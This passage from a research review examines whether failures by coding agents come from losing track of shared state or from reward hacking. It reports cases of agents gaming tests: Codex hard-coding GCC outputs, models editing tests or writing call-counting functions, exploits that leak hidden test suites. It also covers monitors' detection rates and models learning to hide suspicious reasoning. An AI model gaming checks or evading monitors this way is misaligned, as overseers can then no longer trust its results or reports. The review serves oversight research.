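If agents often introduced bugs by losing track of state, we might expect their work to need more repairs than people's. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) tested this in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* They compared 2,275 merged pull requests (proposed sets of changes that had been accepted) by agents with 2,275 by people, all from the same Python projects and periods.

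The researchers divided each project's period of agent use into four equal parts. In every part, the agents' pull requests introduced bugs less often than the human ones. The difference was statistically significant only in the last part, and even there it was tiny. This is evidence against the idea that agents fill ordinary projects with bugs that people soon have to fix.

The comparison is less informative about silent errors because of how it identifies bugs. It uses a method called SZZ, which works backwards from repairs:

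1. Search the project's history for commits (saved sets of changes) whose descriptions contain words such as "bug", "crash" or "fix".
2. Find the lines that each of these commits changed or deleted.
3. Look up which earlier commit last wrote those lines, and label that commit as the one that introduced the bug.

The method can trace only errors that someone has noticed and repaired, so an agent could introduce many unnoticed errors and still have a perfect record.

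Aliasing can also lead the method to the wrong commit. In the profile example from the previous section, `public_view` worked until an agent added a cache to `load_profile`, which made every caller share one dictionary. A maintainer might repair this inside `public_view`:

```python
profile = load_profile(user_id)          # before the repair
profile = load_profile(user_id).copy()   # after the repair
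```

SZZ would trace the bug to the commit that first added that line, although the cache caused it. It would find the right commit only if the maintainer repaired `load_profile` instead. The method works best when the cause and the repair are on the same line, and they often are not when a program reaches data indirectly.

SZZ also makes many mistakes with other kinds of bug. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation of the software they used, in which only 39% of the commits it flagged had introduced a bug, and it missed a third of all the commits that had introduced one. If such mistakes are equally common in both groups, they make the groups look more alike than they are. The study also covers only changes that passed review and does not match the pull requests by type of task. Agents worked most often on documentation, dependencies and tests, which may offer fewer opportunities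 for state errors than other work.

Static analysis can find problems in code before anyone repairs them. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran SonarQube, a static analysis tool, on Python projects before and after 1,210 merged pull requests in which agents had fixed bugs. SonarQube reported new problems in 190 of the pull requests (16%).

Of the 1,190 new problems, 1,059 were "code smells", such as repeated text or overly complicated functions, which make code harder to maintain but not necessarily incorrect. Only 48 were bugs, though SonarQube gave 41 of these its highest severity rating. The most common bug, with 23 cases, was a function call with the wrong number of arguments. An agent might make this mistake if it lost track of a function defined elsewhere, but in Python such a call normally raises an exception when it runs, so the error would soon be noticed.

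The study doesn't compare agents' pull requests with human ones, so it doesn't show whether agents do worse than people. SonarQube checks code against predefined rules and can't determine whether a programmer meant two parts of a program to share a dictionary, so a low bug count is weak evidence that unintended sharing is rare.

### No dataset labels aliasing in agents' bugs

No published dataset appears to label bugs in agent-written code by whether they involve aliasing or another form of indirection. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) sorts bugs into six broad groups, such as functional, syntax and system bugs, and notes that the studies it reviewed rarely report causes specific to AI. *Active-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents look for bugs without a bug report, has a "reference and data flow" group that includes wrong variables, wrong function calls and state that one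 part of a program fails to pass to another. An aliasing bug, such as a list that two objects share by accident, doesn't clearly fit any of these.

The best match is in *BugPilot* (2025), which generates bugs for training coding agents. One of its ten categories covers wrong choices between shallow and deep copies, shared default values, and functions that modify their callers' data. Another covers shared or outdated state, including badly designed caches. The profile example would fit both categories, but the language model that labels the bugs is prompted to choose one. More importantly, the bugs come from training datasets, so their proportions don't show what agents get wrong in everyday use.

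The benchmark by Paina and colleagues gives a rough idea of how common such bugs are. Its category "mutation of shared input data" accounts for 27 of the 2,444 bugs in the human reference set, or 1.1%, and for an average of 2.6% of the bugs that agents found. Missing resets of state account for another 2.3% of the human set. These figures cover bugs that people or agents found, not bugs that agents wrote, and the human figures leave out any that nobody noticed.

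If the rate in agent-written code were also about 1%, existing samples would be far too small to measure it. The 48 bugs that SonarQube found would probably include one such case at most. Estimating the rate to within half a percentage point would take about 1,700 bugs from agent-written code, each reliably labeled by cause. Researchers would also need logs of the sessions in which the agent wrote the code to determine whether it had lost track of state.

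## When a state-tracking error looks like reward hacking

As the shallow copy showed, an honest mistake can produce the same test results as reward hacking, with the visible tests passing and the held-out ones failing. Researchers who measure reward hacking by test results therefore have to decide whether to count honest mistakes as hacking, and some do.

### SpecBench and its reward hacking gap

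*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, ranging in size from a JSON parser, with about 1,500 lines in the reference solution, to an operating system kernel, with about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification, starter code and visible tests that each check one feature. The held-out tests combine these features. For a database, the visible tests check joining, grouping and filtering separately, and a held-out test might use all three in one query. The specification says that users will combine features in this way, and the reference solution passes every test.

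The researchers define the reward hacking gap as the difference between two pass rates:

```
gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate
```

Suppose the task is a small configuration library with 20 visible tests and 10 held-out ones, and the agent builds each configuration with a shallow copy. All 20 visible tests pass because each makes a single configuration. Four held-out tests fail because they add a host to one configuration and then check another. The gap between the visible and held-out pass rates is 100% − 60%, or 40 percentage points, and replacing `copy()` with `deepcopy()` would close it. The size of a gap depends on how many held-out tests a fault affects, not on how serious or deliberate the fault is, and a program that fails every test has a gap of zero because both pass rates are zero.

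About 2,000 runs covered three agents (Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode) and several models. An outer loop repeatedly prompted the agent for improved versions, and two of the three search methods favored the versions that scored best on the visible tests. Nearly all models passed almost all of these tests, but their scores on the held-out tests varied widely.

The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it doesn't reliably predict the gap in any single run. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points with all three search methods. Models with lower scores on the multiple-choice exam MMLU tended to have larger gaps.

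### Isolated features and memorized answers

In one solution to the database task, the agent wrote separate code for each command. The grouping code couldn't find columns that a join had introduced, because the two parts shared no record of which columns existed. The program passed 100% of the visible tests but 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues call this feature isolation and write that it is "not the agent deliberately reward hacking".

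For the C compiler task, Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and saved their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The resulting "compiler" computes a fingerprint of the source code, looks up the saved output and generates a program that prints it. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search method chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests, so the outer loop also contributed to the result.

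In SpecBench's classification of the generated programs by type of failure, deliberate exploits were rare and failures to combine features were much more common. These failures concern state, but they differ from the shallow copy, which leaves two configurations sharing a list they shouldn't. In the database, two parts of the program didn't share information they needed to share. An agent could also write isolated features because it planned the program badly, without misjudging what a variable holds. SpecBench is therefore better evidence about program design than about aliases.

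Another case in the paper shows that a gap can arise without any attempt to pass the visible tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, using a test suite from the GCC project rather than SpecBench's tests. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. It handled more than 97% of the valid programs that combine features, but it often accepted invalid programs, such as one that passes three arguments to a function with two parameters. Zhao and colleagues still describe the 14.5-point gap as reward hacking because the GCC suite never checked invalid programs, but a simpler description is that nobody had tested whether the compiler rejected them.

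### Three explanations of a gap

An agent can leave a gap because it lost track of shared state, because it stopped working once the visible tests passed, or because it knowingly exploited those tests. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues helps separate these explanations. They added tests of combined features to the visible set and left the held-out tests unchanged.

On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. This suggests that the agents could connect the features but had not done so until a test required it, as one would expect if they had stopped early. The task has only 11 held-out tests, though, so the improvement is about three tests. Work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, also fits this explanation. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained the model o3 to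 hold particular beliefs about what people wanted and what an automatic grader would reward. When the two conflicted, o3 favored what the grader would reward, increasingly so as its training progressed. A model with this tendency has little reason to check combinations that no test covers.

On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points after the researchers added tests, and on several other tasks it barely changed. The agents now had an incentive to combine the features and still failed, which suggests that they lacked the ability. Weaker models also had larger gaps, which supports the same explanation. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper on the motives behind models' bad behavior, reports that reward hacking is strategic in frontier models but not in weaker ones. If that holds for SpecBench, the models with the largest gaps were the least likely to be exploiting the tests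 on purpose. But losing track of shared state is only one form of inability, and these results don't distinguish it from poor planning or difficulty with C.

The table of saved outputs is the clearest sign that the agent knew it was using an exploit. An agent would not save another compiler's outputs by accident, and this one had already shown that it could write part of a real compiler.

The explanations can also overlap. An agent may half-suspect that two configurations share a list but not check because every test has passed.

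### Whether reward hacking requires intent

Zhao and colleagues have good reason to apply one name to all of these failures. They take their definition from a 2022 paper by Joar Skalse and colleagues, in which reward hacking means that optimizing a substitute measure leads away from the true objective. This definition doesn't depend on what the agent knows or wants. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) likewise describes reward hacking as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, often by optimizing the objective exactly as specified. In a well-known early example, a simulated boat drove in circles collecting bonuses and never finished its race. The term fits even though nobody supposes that the boat's controller meant to deceive anyone. The motive also makes no immediate difference to a user whose database returns wrong answers.

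But a definition without intent still has to separate a score that the agent obtained in an unintended way from a score that is high because the tests are incomplete. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, objects that SpecBench counts the whole gap as hacking, and proposes a way to make this separation. In Kezendirane's test environment, an agent has to match customer orders with delivery records. Its visible score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete, and it can raise the score by removing orders from the list or marking them complete without doing the work. A program then undoes any such step and recalculates the score. Three scripted examples with six orders show the difference:

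| What the agent did | Visible score | Real progress | Visible score after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processed all six orders, made mistakes in three, and marked all complete | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Processed three orders and marked all six complete | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Processed three orders and removed the others from its list | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The agent's manipulation produced the high score only in the last two rows. The same reasoning applies to code, although Kezendirane did not test it on code. Without the saved outputs, Codex's table would pass hardly any visible tests. Replacing the shallow copy with a deep copy would leave the visible score at 100%, so the error contributed nothing to it. By this standard the table is reward hacking and the shallow copy is an ordinary bug, and the same probably goes for the database. Kezendirane notes that the method classifies behavior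 and can't distinguish a deliberate shortcut from confusion. For example, an agent might remove orders from its list because it misunderstood what the list was for.

### Tests that leave less room for honest mistakes

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong et al., 2025) alters the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification, so an agent that follows the specification cannot pass. The researchers told agents to follow the specification and counted every pass as cheating. One version changes a single expected value, for example from 2 to 3. Another adds a second test that requires a different result from the same code. A forgotten alias would rarely produce a pass, because the program would have to be wrong in exactly the way the altered test requires.

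GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered software issues when one value was wrong and 54% when two tests conflicted. On short programming problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote functions that counted their own calls to return different results for the same input. Writing such functions requires fairly good control of program state.

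Even here, not every pass shows bad intent. On short problems with tests that conflicted with the specification, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 92% under looser instructions to 1% under the strictest. The loosest prompt asked the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible, while the strictest told it to stop and report faulty tests. Under the loosest prompt, a model may have guessed which of the two instructions mattered more.

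High cheating rates on impossible tasks also don't show how often models cheat when they could succeed honestly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), by Kunvar Thaman, measures this with tasks that have both honest solutions and shortcuts. The 13 frontier models tested took the shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of cases, according to Kezendirane.

To find out what a gap between visible and held-out tests usually means, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, compared test results with human judgment. Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI worked on 154 hard contest problems in a folder that contained most of the tests, so they could copy the answers or edit the tests. The researchers held back up to 30% of the tests for each problem, asked language models to judge the solutions, and reviewed suspicious cases themselves. Fourteen solutions passed all the visible tests and failed at least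 one held-out test:

| What the reviewers found | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking, such as stored answers | 7 |
| A rule of thumb that doesn't solve the general problem | 3 |
| An honest solution that was too slow | 3 |
| An honest solution that missed a special case | 1 |

A gap therefore indicated reward hacking in half of the cases. The share is probably lower in SpecBench, because its held-out tests are harder by design and honest solutions have many more ways to fail them. EvilGenie's held-out tests are a random sample of the original tests, so an honest solution that passes the visible tests will usually pass the held-out ones too.

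Held-out tests also missed some bad solutions. In three cases, Claude Code's rule of thumb passed every test. Model judges did better on problems with clear specifications. GPT-5 raised one false alarm on these and had no known misses, but there were only 12 cases to find. Contest solutions are also short, and in *ImpossibleBench*, model-based monitors detected 86% to 89% of cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on software issues.

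*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) plants opportunities to cheat in text games, such as a file containing the answer or a bug in the code that enforces the rules. It offers two arguments that models exploit these on purpose. First, some models acknowledge the rules and dismiss legitimate moves in their written reasoning before cheating. Second, models that cheat once tend to cheat again. In series of ten word-guessing games where memory carried over between games, three models that had opened the answer file almost always went back to it.

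The argument from written reasoning is stronger, but it has limits. *BAITBENCH* (2026) examined 681 machine-learning runs that two model judges had both labeled as reward hacking. In 59.3% of them, the agent named the shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid. But in 42.7% of the 681, it named the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy, so an agent can know what it is doing without recognizing that the user would object. An agent that doesn't mention a shortcut may still have known about it, because models don't write down everything that affects their answers.

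Repetition rules out a random slip, but a lasting misunderstanding can also cause repeated errors. For example, an agent that wrongly assumes `copy()` also duplicates the lists inside a dictionary will make the same mistake every time. A state-tracking error could also trigger some of the planted bugs. In Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between pegs, the bug lets a player put a larger disk on a smaller one. A model that had lost track of which disk was on top could do this by mistake, and the benchmark would record a hack. Across 12 models, the average hack rate was 34.8% for such bugs and 12.7% for hidden answer files, which are harder to use by accident. This comparison is only suggestive because the two kinds of hack differ in other ways. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a weaker model may trigger a bug inadvertently.

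### How common explicit cheating is

None of this ambiguity means that deliberate cheating is rare in general. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reviewed the evidence for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI. Many of the cases in the review can't be failures of state tracking:

- METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode. Its methods included elaborate ways of stealing the grading criteria.
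- Cursor, which makes a code editor, had a model audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful runs the agent had looked up a known fix and not worked one out.
- In another METR evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite.

These figures come from tests in which cheating was possible and often useful, so they aren't rates for ordinary programming. In everyday sessions, judges found severe overselling less than 2% of the time. But Claude Code was also running Opus 4.6 when it showed large gaps in SpecBench, so some of those gaps may have come from cheating.

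Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor and *ImpossibleBench* found that they generally do, each with one model family as an exception, while SpecBench found the opposite. A likely reason is that SpecBench mostly measures failure, and more capable models fail less.

### A diagnostic for the shared list

If an agent made a mistake because it lacked a piece of information, supplying that information should change what it does, but it should make little difference if the agent already knew. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues used similar reasoning in *Why Did My Model Do That?* to investigate why models deceive or take shortcuts. They found that changing the prompt or the environment was by far the most effective way to test an explanation.

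Suppose an agent has submitted this code, and the visible tests create only one configuration:

```python
defaults = {"retries": 3, "hosts": []}

def make_config():
    return defaults.copy()
```

An overseer could return to a saved copy of the session and continue it in three ways. One group of runs would receive only a request to check the work again. Another would learn that all configurations share one list of hosts. The last would see a failing test that adds a host to one configuration and expects a second to have none. Afterwards, the overseer would run new tests that the agent had not seen. The three explanations lead to different predictions:

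| Explanation | Asked to check again | Told that the list is shared | Shown the failing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lost track of shared state | Usually leaves the bug | Repairs it | Repairs it, and the new tests pass |
| It stopped when the tests passed | Often finds the bug | Repairs it | Repairs it, and the new tests pass |
| It knowingly exploited the tests | Leaves the bug | Leaves the bug | Satisfies this test, but new ones fail |

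These are predictions, because none of the studies above ran this experiment on an aliasing bug. SpecBench's added tests come closest to the last column. For the first column, the relevant evidence is an earlier study by the same team, which the SpecBench paper reprints. The researchers asked agents to check their own work for signs of reward hacking whenever their visible score improved. The share of hacked results fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on one benchmark but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on another, so asking an agent to check again may have unpredictable effects.

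The repair itself can be informative. An agent might write a version of `make_config` that returns a deep copy only when a testing framework is running. That would be hard to explain as a misunderstanding, because the agent would have to know exactly what was wrong. This version is harder to judge:

```python
def make_config():
    defaults["hosts"].clear()
    return defaults.copy()
```

The second configuration now starts with no hosts, so it passes the test that the overseer showed. But clearing the shared list also deletes the host from the first configuration. This code could come from an agent that only wanted to make the test pass, or from one that still didn't understand that the list was shared. The second agent should repair the bug properly once it is told that the list is shared.

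A larger problem is that the agent also learns from a hint that somebody is watching. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating bad behavior by AI models, describes a case in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt to improve another model's mathematics. It often copied the answers to the practice problems into the prompt, but stopped when it had to record after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The essay attributes the original behavior to poor judgment, but a model that knew it was cheating might also stop once it had to report on itself. To reduce this problem, an overseer could put the fact about the shared list in a code comment that the agent reads while working, and compare the results with those for an equally prominent but irrelevant comment.

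The overseer should also write down the predictions in advance. Almost any bad behavior will disappear with enough changes to the prompt, and it would then be easy to excuse all of it as confusion.

### The cost of each mistake

The cause of a gap shouldn't affect whether the code is accepted. A program that mixes up two customers' settings is unacceptable whether or not the agent knew. The cause matters for what the overseer does next, and mistaking a state-tracking error for reward hacking has different consequences from the reverse mistake.

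Treating an honest error as deceit leads to the wrong remedy, because closer surveillance or penalties for cheating won't teach an agent which objects share a list. False accusations can also overwhelm reviewers. With one prompt, a small monitor that Kezendirane tested caught 13 of 14 exploit attempts but also flagged 15 of 29 honest failures with inflated scores. If 5 of every 100 runs with a gap involved an exploit, the monitor would flag about 54 of the 100 at those rates, and fewer than 5 of those would be exploits. A more capable model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, caught 9 of the 14 and flagged 1 of the 29, so it would flag about three exploits and three honest failures per 100 runs. Both estimates rest on small samples. The warning-shot essay adds that sensational reports about AI behavior make later reports of genuine cases less credible.

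Mistaking deceit for an honest error can be more dangerous than the reverse. The essay gives the example of a model that deletes the code used to monitor it. If the model was confused, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them may be enough, but a model that deleted the code on purpose would look for a way around the filter. An agent that memorizes test answers can respond to additional visible tests by memorizing those answers too. If an exploit earns a high score during training, training also reinforces it. Rogero cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research.

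Rogero notes that when developers penalize models for reasoning that a monitor finds suspicious, the models can learn to hide that reasoning and continue to cheat. Overreacting in training could therefore destroy some of the best evidence for distinguishing state-tracking errors from reward hacking.

Given these consequences, an overseer can by default treat an isolated gap as a bug, give the agent the missing information and check the repair with new tests. Stored answers, edited tests and code that behaves differently under testing warrant immediate investigation, because an agent that had merely lost track of a list would have no reason to produce them. This approach is a judgment that the studies did not test.

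## What tests, reviewers and analysis tools catch

An overseer has to learn that an agent shared a list by mistake before asking why. Tests, reviewers and analysis tools each check a different part of a program, so they miss different aliasing errors.

### A test that reads through the other name

A test exposes unintended sharing only if it changes an object through one name and then reads it through another. For the configuration library, that takes five lines:

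```python
def test_configs_are_independent():
    a = make_config()
    b = make_config()
    a["hosts"].append("x")
    assert b["hosts"] == []
```

This test fails with `copy()` and passes with `deepcopy()`. It also fails with the incorrect fix that clears the shared list each time someone asks for a new configuration, because the test creates both configurations before changing either.

Writing this test is easy for someone who already suspects the sharing. Property-based testing relies less on suspicion. The programmer states a rule that should always hold, and a program checks it on many random inputs. Here the rule is that two configurations behave like two dictionaries that somebody built separately:

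```python
import random

def test_random_changes():
    for trial in range(100):
        real = [make_config(), make_config()]
        expected = [{"retries": 3, "hosts": []},
                    {"retries": 3, "hosts": []}]
        for step in range(5):
            i = random.randrange(2)
            if random.random() < 0.5:
                real[i]["hosts"].append("x")
                expected[i]["hosts"].append("x")
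            else:
                real[i]["retries"] = step
                expected[i]["retries"] = step
            assert real == expected
```

Any added host exposes the bug, so a single trial misses it only if all five steps change the retry count, which happens once in 32 trials on average. Even a version of the test with one configuration would find the bug, partly by luck, because the first trial to add a host leaves it in the defaults and a later trial then starts with a host that shouldn't be there. If the test suite reloaded the defaults before every trial, as some projects do to keep tests independent, that version would always pass.

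Mutation testing checks whether tests catch faults. A tool makes small faulty changes to a correct program, producing versions called mutants. If at least one test fails on a mutant, the tests have "killed" it. For example, a mutant might replace the correct `deepcopy()` in `make_config` with `copy()`. If it survives, no test changes a nested value through one name and then checks it through the other. Many tools mainly alter comparisons and arithmetic, so a team might have to add this replacement to the tool's list of changes.

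Some mutants survive because they behave identically to the original code, so no test could catch them. These are called equivalent mutants. Swapping `copy()` and `deepcopy()` would produce one if the configuration held only numbers and strings. Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, cite estimates that 4% to 39% of mutants in real projects are equivalent. No algorithm can identify all of them.

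Shu and colleagues tested whether language models could identify equivalent mutants, using 3,302 pairs of original and mutated methods in Java and 1,088 in C. The best models were small code models fine-tuned for the task, which had higher F1 scores than ten earlier methods. Models that received only a prompt did worse. All the pairs came from 37 programs, so the results may not carry over to other code. Wrongly classifying a mutant as equivalent is also easy to overlook, because a team that discards the mutant won't write the test that would have killed it.

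### Whether agents supply matching tests

An agent's pull request often includes tests, but the tests may not check what the agent changed. *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) compared 1,454 pull requests by agents with the same number by people, matched by repository, date and approximate size. For each pull request, it assessed whether the evidence matched the work at four levels, from the stated requirement down to unit tests. A language model judged three levels, and a fixed rule decided the unit-test level.

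Agents left work without a matching check less often than people did at all four levels, contrary to what the researchers had predicted. At the unit-test level, agents changed code without a matching test in 42.3% of the applicable cases, compared with 48.4% for people.

These results are weak evidence that agents verify their work better. The researchers had required their method to agree with human raters at least 80% of the time, but it agreed only 4% to 60% of the time. The two raters also barely agreed with each other, so their labels are a poor standard. Agents linked their changes to an issue far more often than people did (29.7% against 11.6%), which may have biased the model judge in their favor. When Dautovi and Wu adjusted for issue links, size and the presence of tests, the agents' advantage at the unit-test level disappeared.

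The fixed rule also provides little evidence about aliasing. It accepts any new test, or an existing one with a suitable file name, without checking that the test runs the changed code. A test that creates only one configuration would count as a match for the shallow copy.

### People reading a diff

Human reviewers usually read a diff, which shows the lines that changed and a few around them. When the agent in the earlier profile example adds its cache, the reviewer sees this:

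```diff
 def load_profile(user_id):
-    return read_from_database(user_id)
+    if user_id not in cache:
+        cache[user_id] = read_from_database(user_id)
+    return cache[user_id]
```

Nothing in these lines is wrong. The line that now damages the shared dictionary, `profile["email"] = "hidden"`, is in `public_view`, which the agent didn't touch. To find the error, the reviewer has to look up every caller of `load_profile` and check whether any of them modifies the dictionary it returns.

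Pull requests by agents often show no sign that a person looked at them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 of them in popular GitHub repositories. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and 16% had some human participation. Maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment, so people probably looked at more than 16%.

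It would be easy to conclude that people neglect agents' work in particular. The comparison within repositories that had pull requests from both groups suggests otherwise:

| | Pull requests by agents | Pull requests by people |
|---|---|---|
| Any recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| Some human participation | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Reviews only from people | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Human comments that give an AI agent instructions | 25.9% | 1.6% |

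People took part about equally often, but differently. On agents' pull requests, a quarter of their comments told an agent to do something, such as fix a failing check, and the people who wrote those comments may not have read the code independently. Duma and colleagues did not control for the size or difficulty of the changes.

Other studies suggest that reviewers are warier of AI-written code but check it in much the same way. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, most of whom reported less initial trust in AI-written pull requests but described largely the same range of checks as for human ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code. The extra rounds could reflect more care, more defects or just more back-and-forth with an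 agent.

In the eye-tracking experiment *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), participants reviewed four human-written Python files, some with passages labeled as AI-written. The label made participants spend more time on a passage but not examine it more thoroughly. Extra time on the labeled lines would help little with the cache, because the damage happens in a function outside the diff.

These studies measured activity, attitudes and attention, but not how many defects reviewers caught, so the share of aliasing errors that people find in agents' code remains unknown.

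### Models reading code

A model reviewer can read every caller of a function, but it still has to follow the state correctly. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 500 tasks from a competition for program-verification tools. Each task gives the model a C program of up to 400 lines and a property, such as never accessing invalid memory or always terminating. The model has to decide whether the property holds on every run. In half the tasks, at least one run violates it.

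Nearly all of the 14 models recognized correct programs over 90% of the time, but four missed more than half of the violations. Detection was much worse in longer programs. The base version of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, detected 80.8% of violations in programs of up to 25 lines and 30.4% in programs of 101 to 200 lines.

The model was then trained on 3,208 bug traces from a symbolic execution engine, which runs a program with symbols in place of inputs and records the contents of memory and the conditions for taking each path. After this training, and with written reasoning turned on, the model detected 91.7% of violations in the shortest programs and 57.1% in programs of 101 to 200 lines.

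Training on traces combined with written reasoning raised the overall detection rate from 49.4% to 67.3%. The traces themselves appear to have helped, since training on the same C files without them lowered the rate to 40.2%, and written reasoning without training on traces left it almost unchanged at 48.0%. However, the trained model was right about fewer of the correct programs (78.0%, down from 90.7%), mainly because it ran out of space before giving an answer.

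Some other models did much better, but larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones. GPT-OSS-20B, with 20 billion parameters, detected 84.1% of all violations, while Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion, detected 50.2%, barely more than the base version of Qwen3-8B. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall rate, 92.0%, and detected 77.7% of violations in programs of 101 to 200 lines, even without extended reasoning. Among the properties tested, its detection rate was lowest for memory safety, the one most closely tied to pointers, at 85.5%. Its false-alarm rate was only 1.7%, but most code in real projects is correct, and if 2 programs in 100 contained a violation, about half of its warnings would be false at these rates.

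Bayer and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 classify the 1,069 violations that the 14 models missed in one round of tests. The last column of the table gives a hypothetical equivalent for the shared host list:

| Type of failure | Share | Equivalent for the shared list |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the case that triggers the bug | 44% | Considers only one configuration |
| Found the problem but dismissed it | 27% | Notices the sharing and assumes nobody will add a host |
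| Reasoned incorrectly | 19% | Thinks `copy()` also copies the list |
| Confused "some runs" with "every run" | 8% | Sees one run with separate lists and concludes they are always separate |
| Analyzed the code superficially | 1% | Approves the function without tracing the list |

In the second type, the reviewer tracks the state well enough but doesn't treat the result as an error. In one program, a call cleared 41 bytes for a structure that was only 40 bytes long. The model Devstral 2 worked out both sizes correctly, but called the extra byte acceptable because it was still on the stack. A reviewer like this needs a stricter standard for what counts as an error.

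Real code review is harder because nobody tells the reviewer which property to check. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tests AI reviewers on 584 pull requests with known defects, and the best systems caught about a third of the defects. The share of a system's comments that were useful was a poor guide to how many defects it found. For example, 78.0% of the comments by Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. The two research systems in the benchmark could not run code, so an agent that writes and runs its own tests might find more.

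Model reviewers can lose track of workspace state too. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) reports that in reviews with several rounds, models sometimes rely on old comments or outdated code and flag a defect that a later commit has already fixed. They also stop tracking defects that are still there. Asking for a more thorough review doesn't reliably help, because more elaborate prompts can make models criticize correct code more often (*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, 2026).

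### Shared blind spots

A reviewer that uses the same model as the agent may repeat the agent's mistake. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an author and a reviewer from the same model family are like two samples from one source, and that a reviewer without an outside specification can only compare the code with itself. Two reviewers who each catch a third of the defects would together catch 56% if their misses were independent, but still only a third if they missed the same ones.

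*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, and more strongly when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. Its main analysis used multiple-choice questions, where two models can easily choose the same tempting wrong answer. A missed alias is a different kind of error, so the correlation may be stronger or weaker there.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured how much the findings of separate reviews overlap. The reviews covered 30 pieces of work written by Claude Opus 4.6, ten of which were code. Each of the 30 contained five planted errors. Two separate reviews by Opus 4.6 shared 52% of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37% to 46%. One review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Opus 4.6.

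Reviewing with a different model probably helps, but perhaps not because that model misses different errors. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, which may simply have been the stronger reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than the author model. On the code alone, the author model scored highest when it reviewed in a fresh session, which doesn't fit well with the idea that it can't find its own mistakes. None of the planted error types was specifically about aliasing.

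Two models from different companies may also have the same weaknesses. *Beyond Blind Spots* (2025) examined how models judged 100 faulty COBOL programs and found that they tended to struggle when a problem depended on several lines or on code elsewhere. It proposes adding hints from a conventional analysis to the judging model's prompt. For the cache, a hint could list the functions that change what `load_profile` returns.

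### Alias analyzers and sanitizers

An alias analyzer can supply that list. For supported code, a sound analyzer would not miss the link between `public_view` and the function that sends receipts. But it over-approximates, so it also reports links that no run produces, and many of the real links are harmless because a program may share thousands of objects on purpose. Reporting only the objects that one function changes and another reads would remove some of the noise, but the tool still couldn't distinguish an object shared on purpose, such as a registry, from one shared by mistake. Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* that static analysis can also require elaborate setup of build files.

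Sanitizers have the opposite strengths. A compiler adds checks to a C or C++ program, which then stops when it misuses memory during a run. This catches one dangerous kind of aliasing error:

```c
char *a = malloc(8);
char *b = a;
free(a);
b[0] = 'x';   // AddressSanitizer stops the program here
```

The program freed the memory through `a` and then used it through `b`. A sanitizer rarely raises a false alarm, because it reports something that actually happened. However, a program typically runs about half as fast with AddressSanitizer and uses more memory, and the tool finds nothing on paths that the tests don't take. It also doesn't report two pointers that refer to the same valid object. A C version of the shared host list would pass, since every read and write in it is legal.

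### Languages that limit sharing or change

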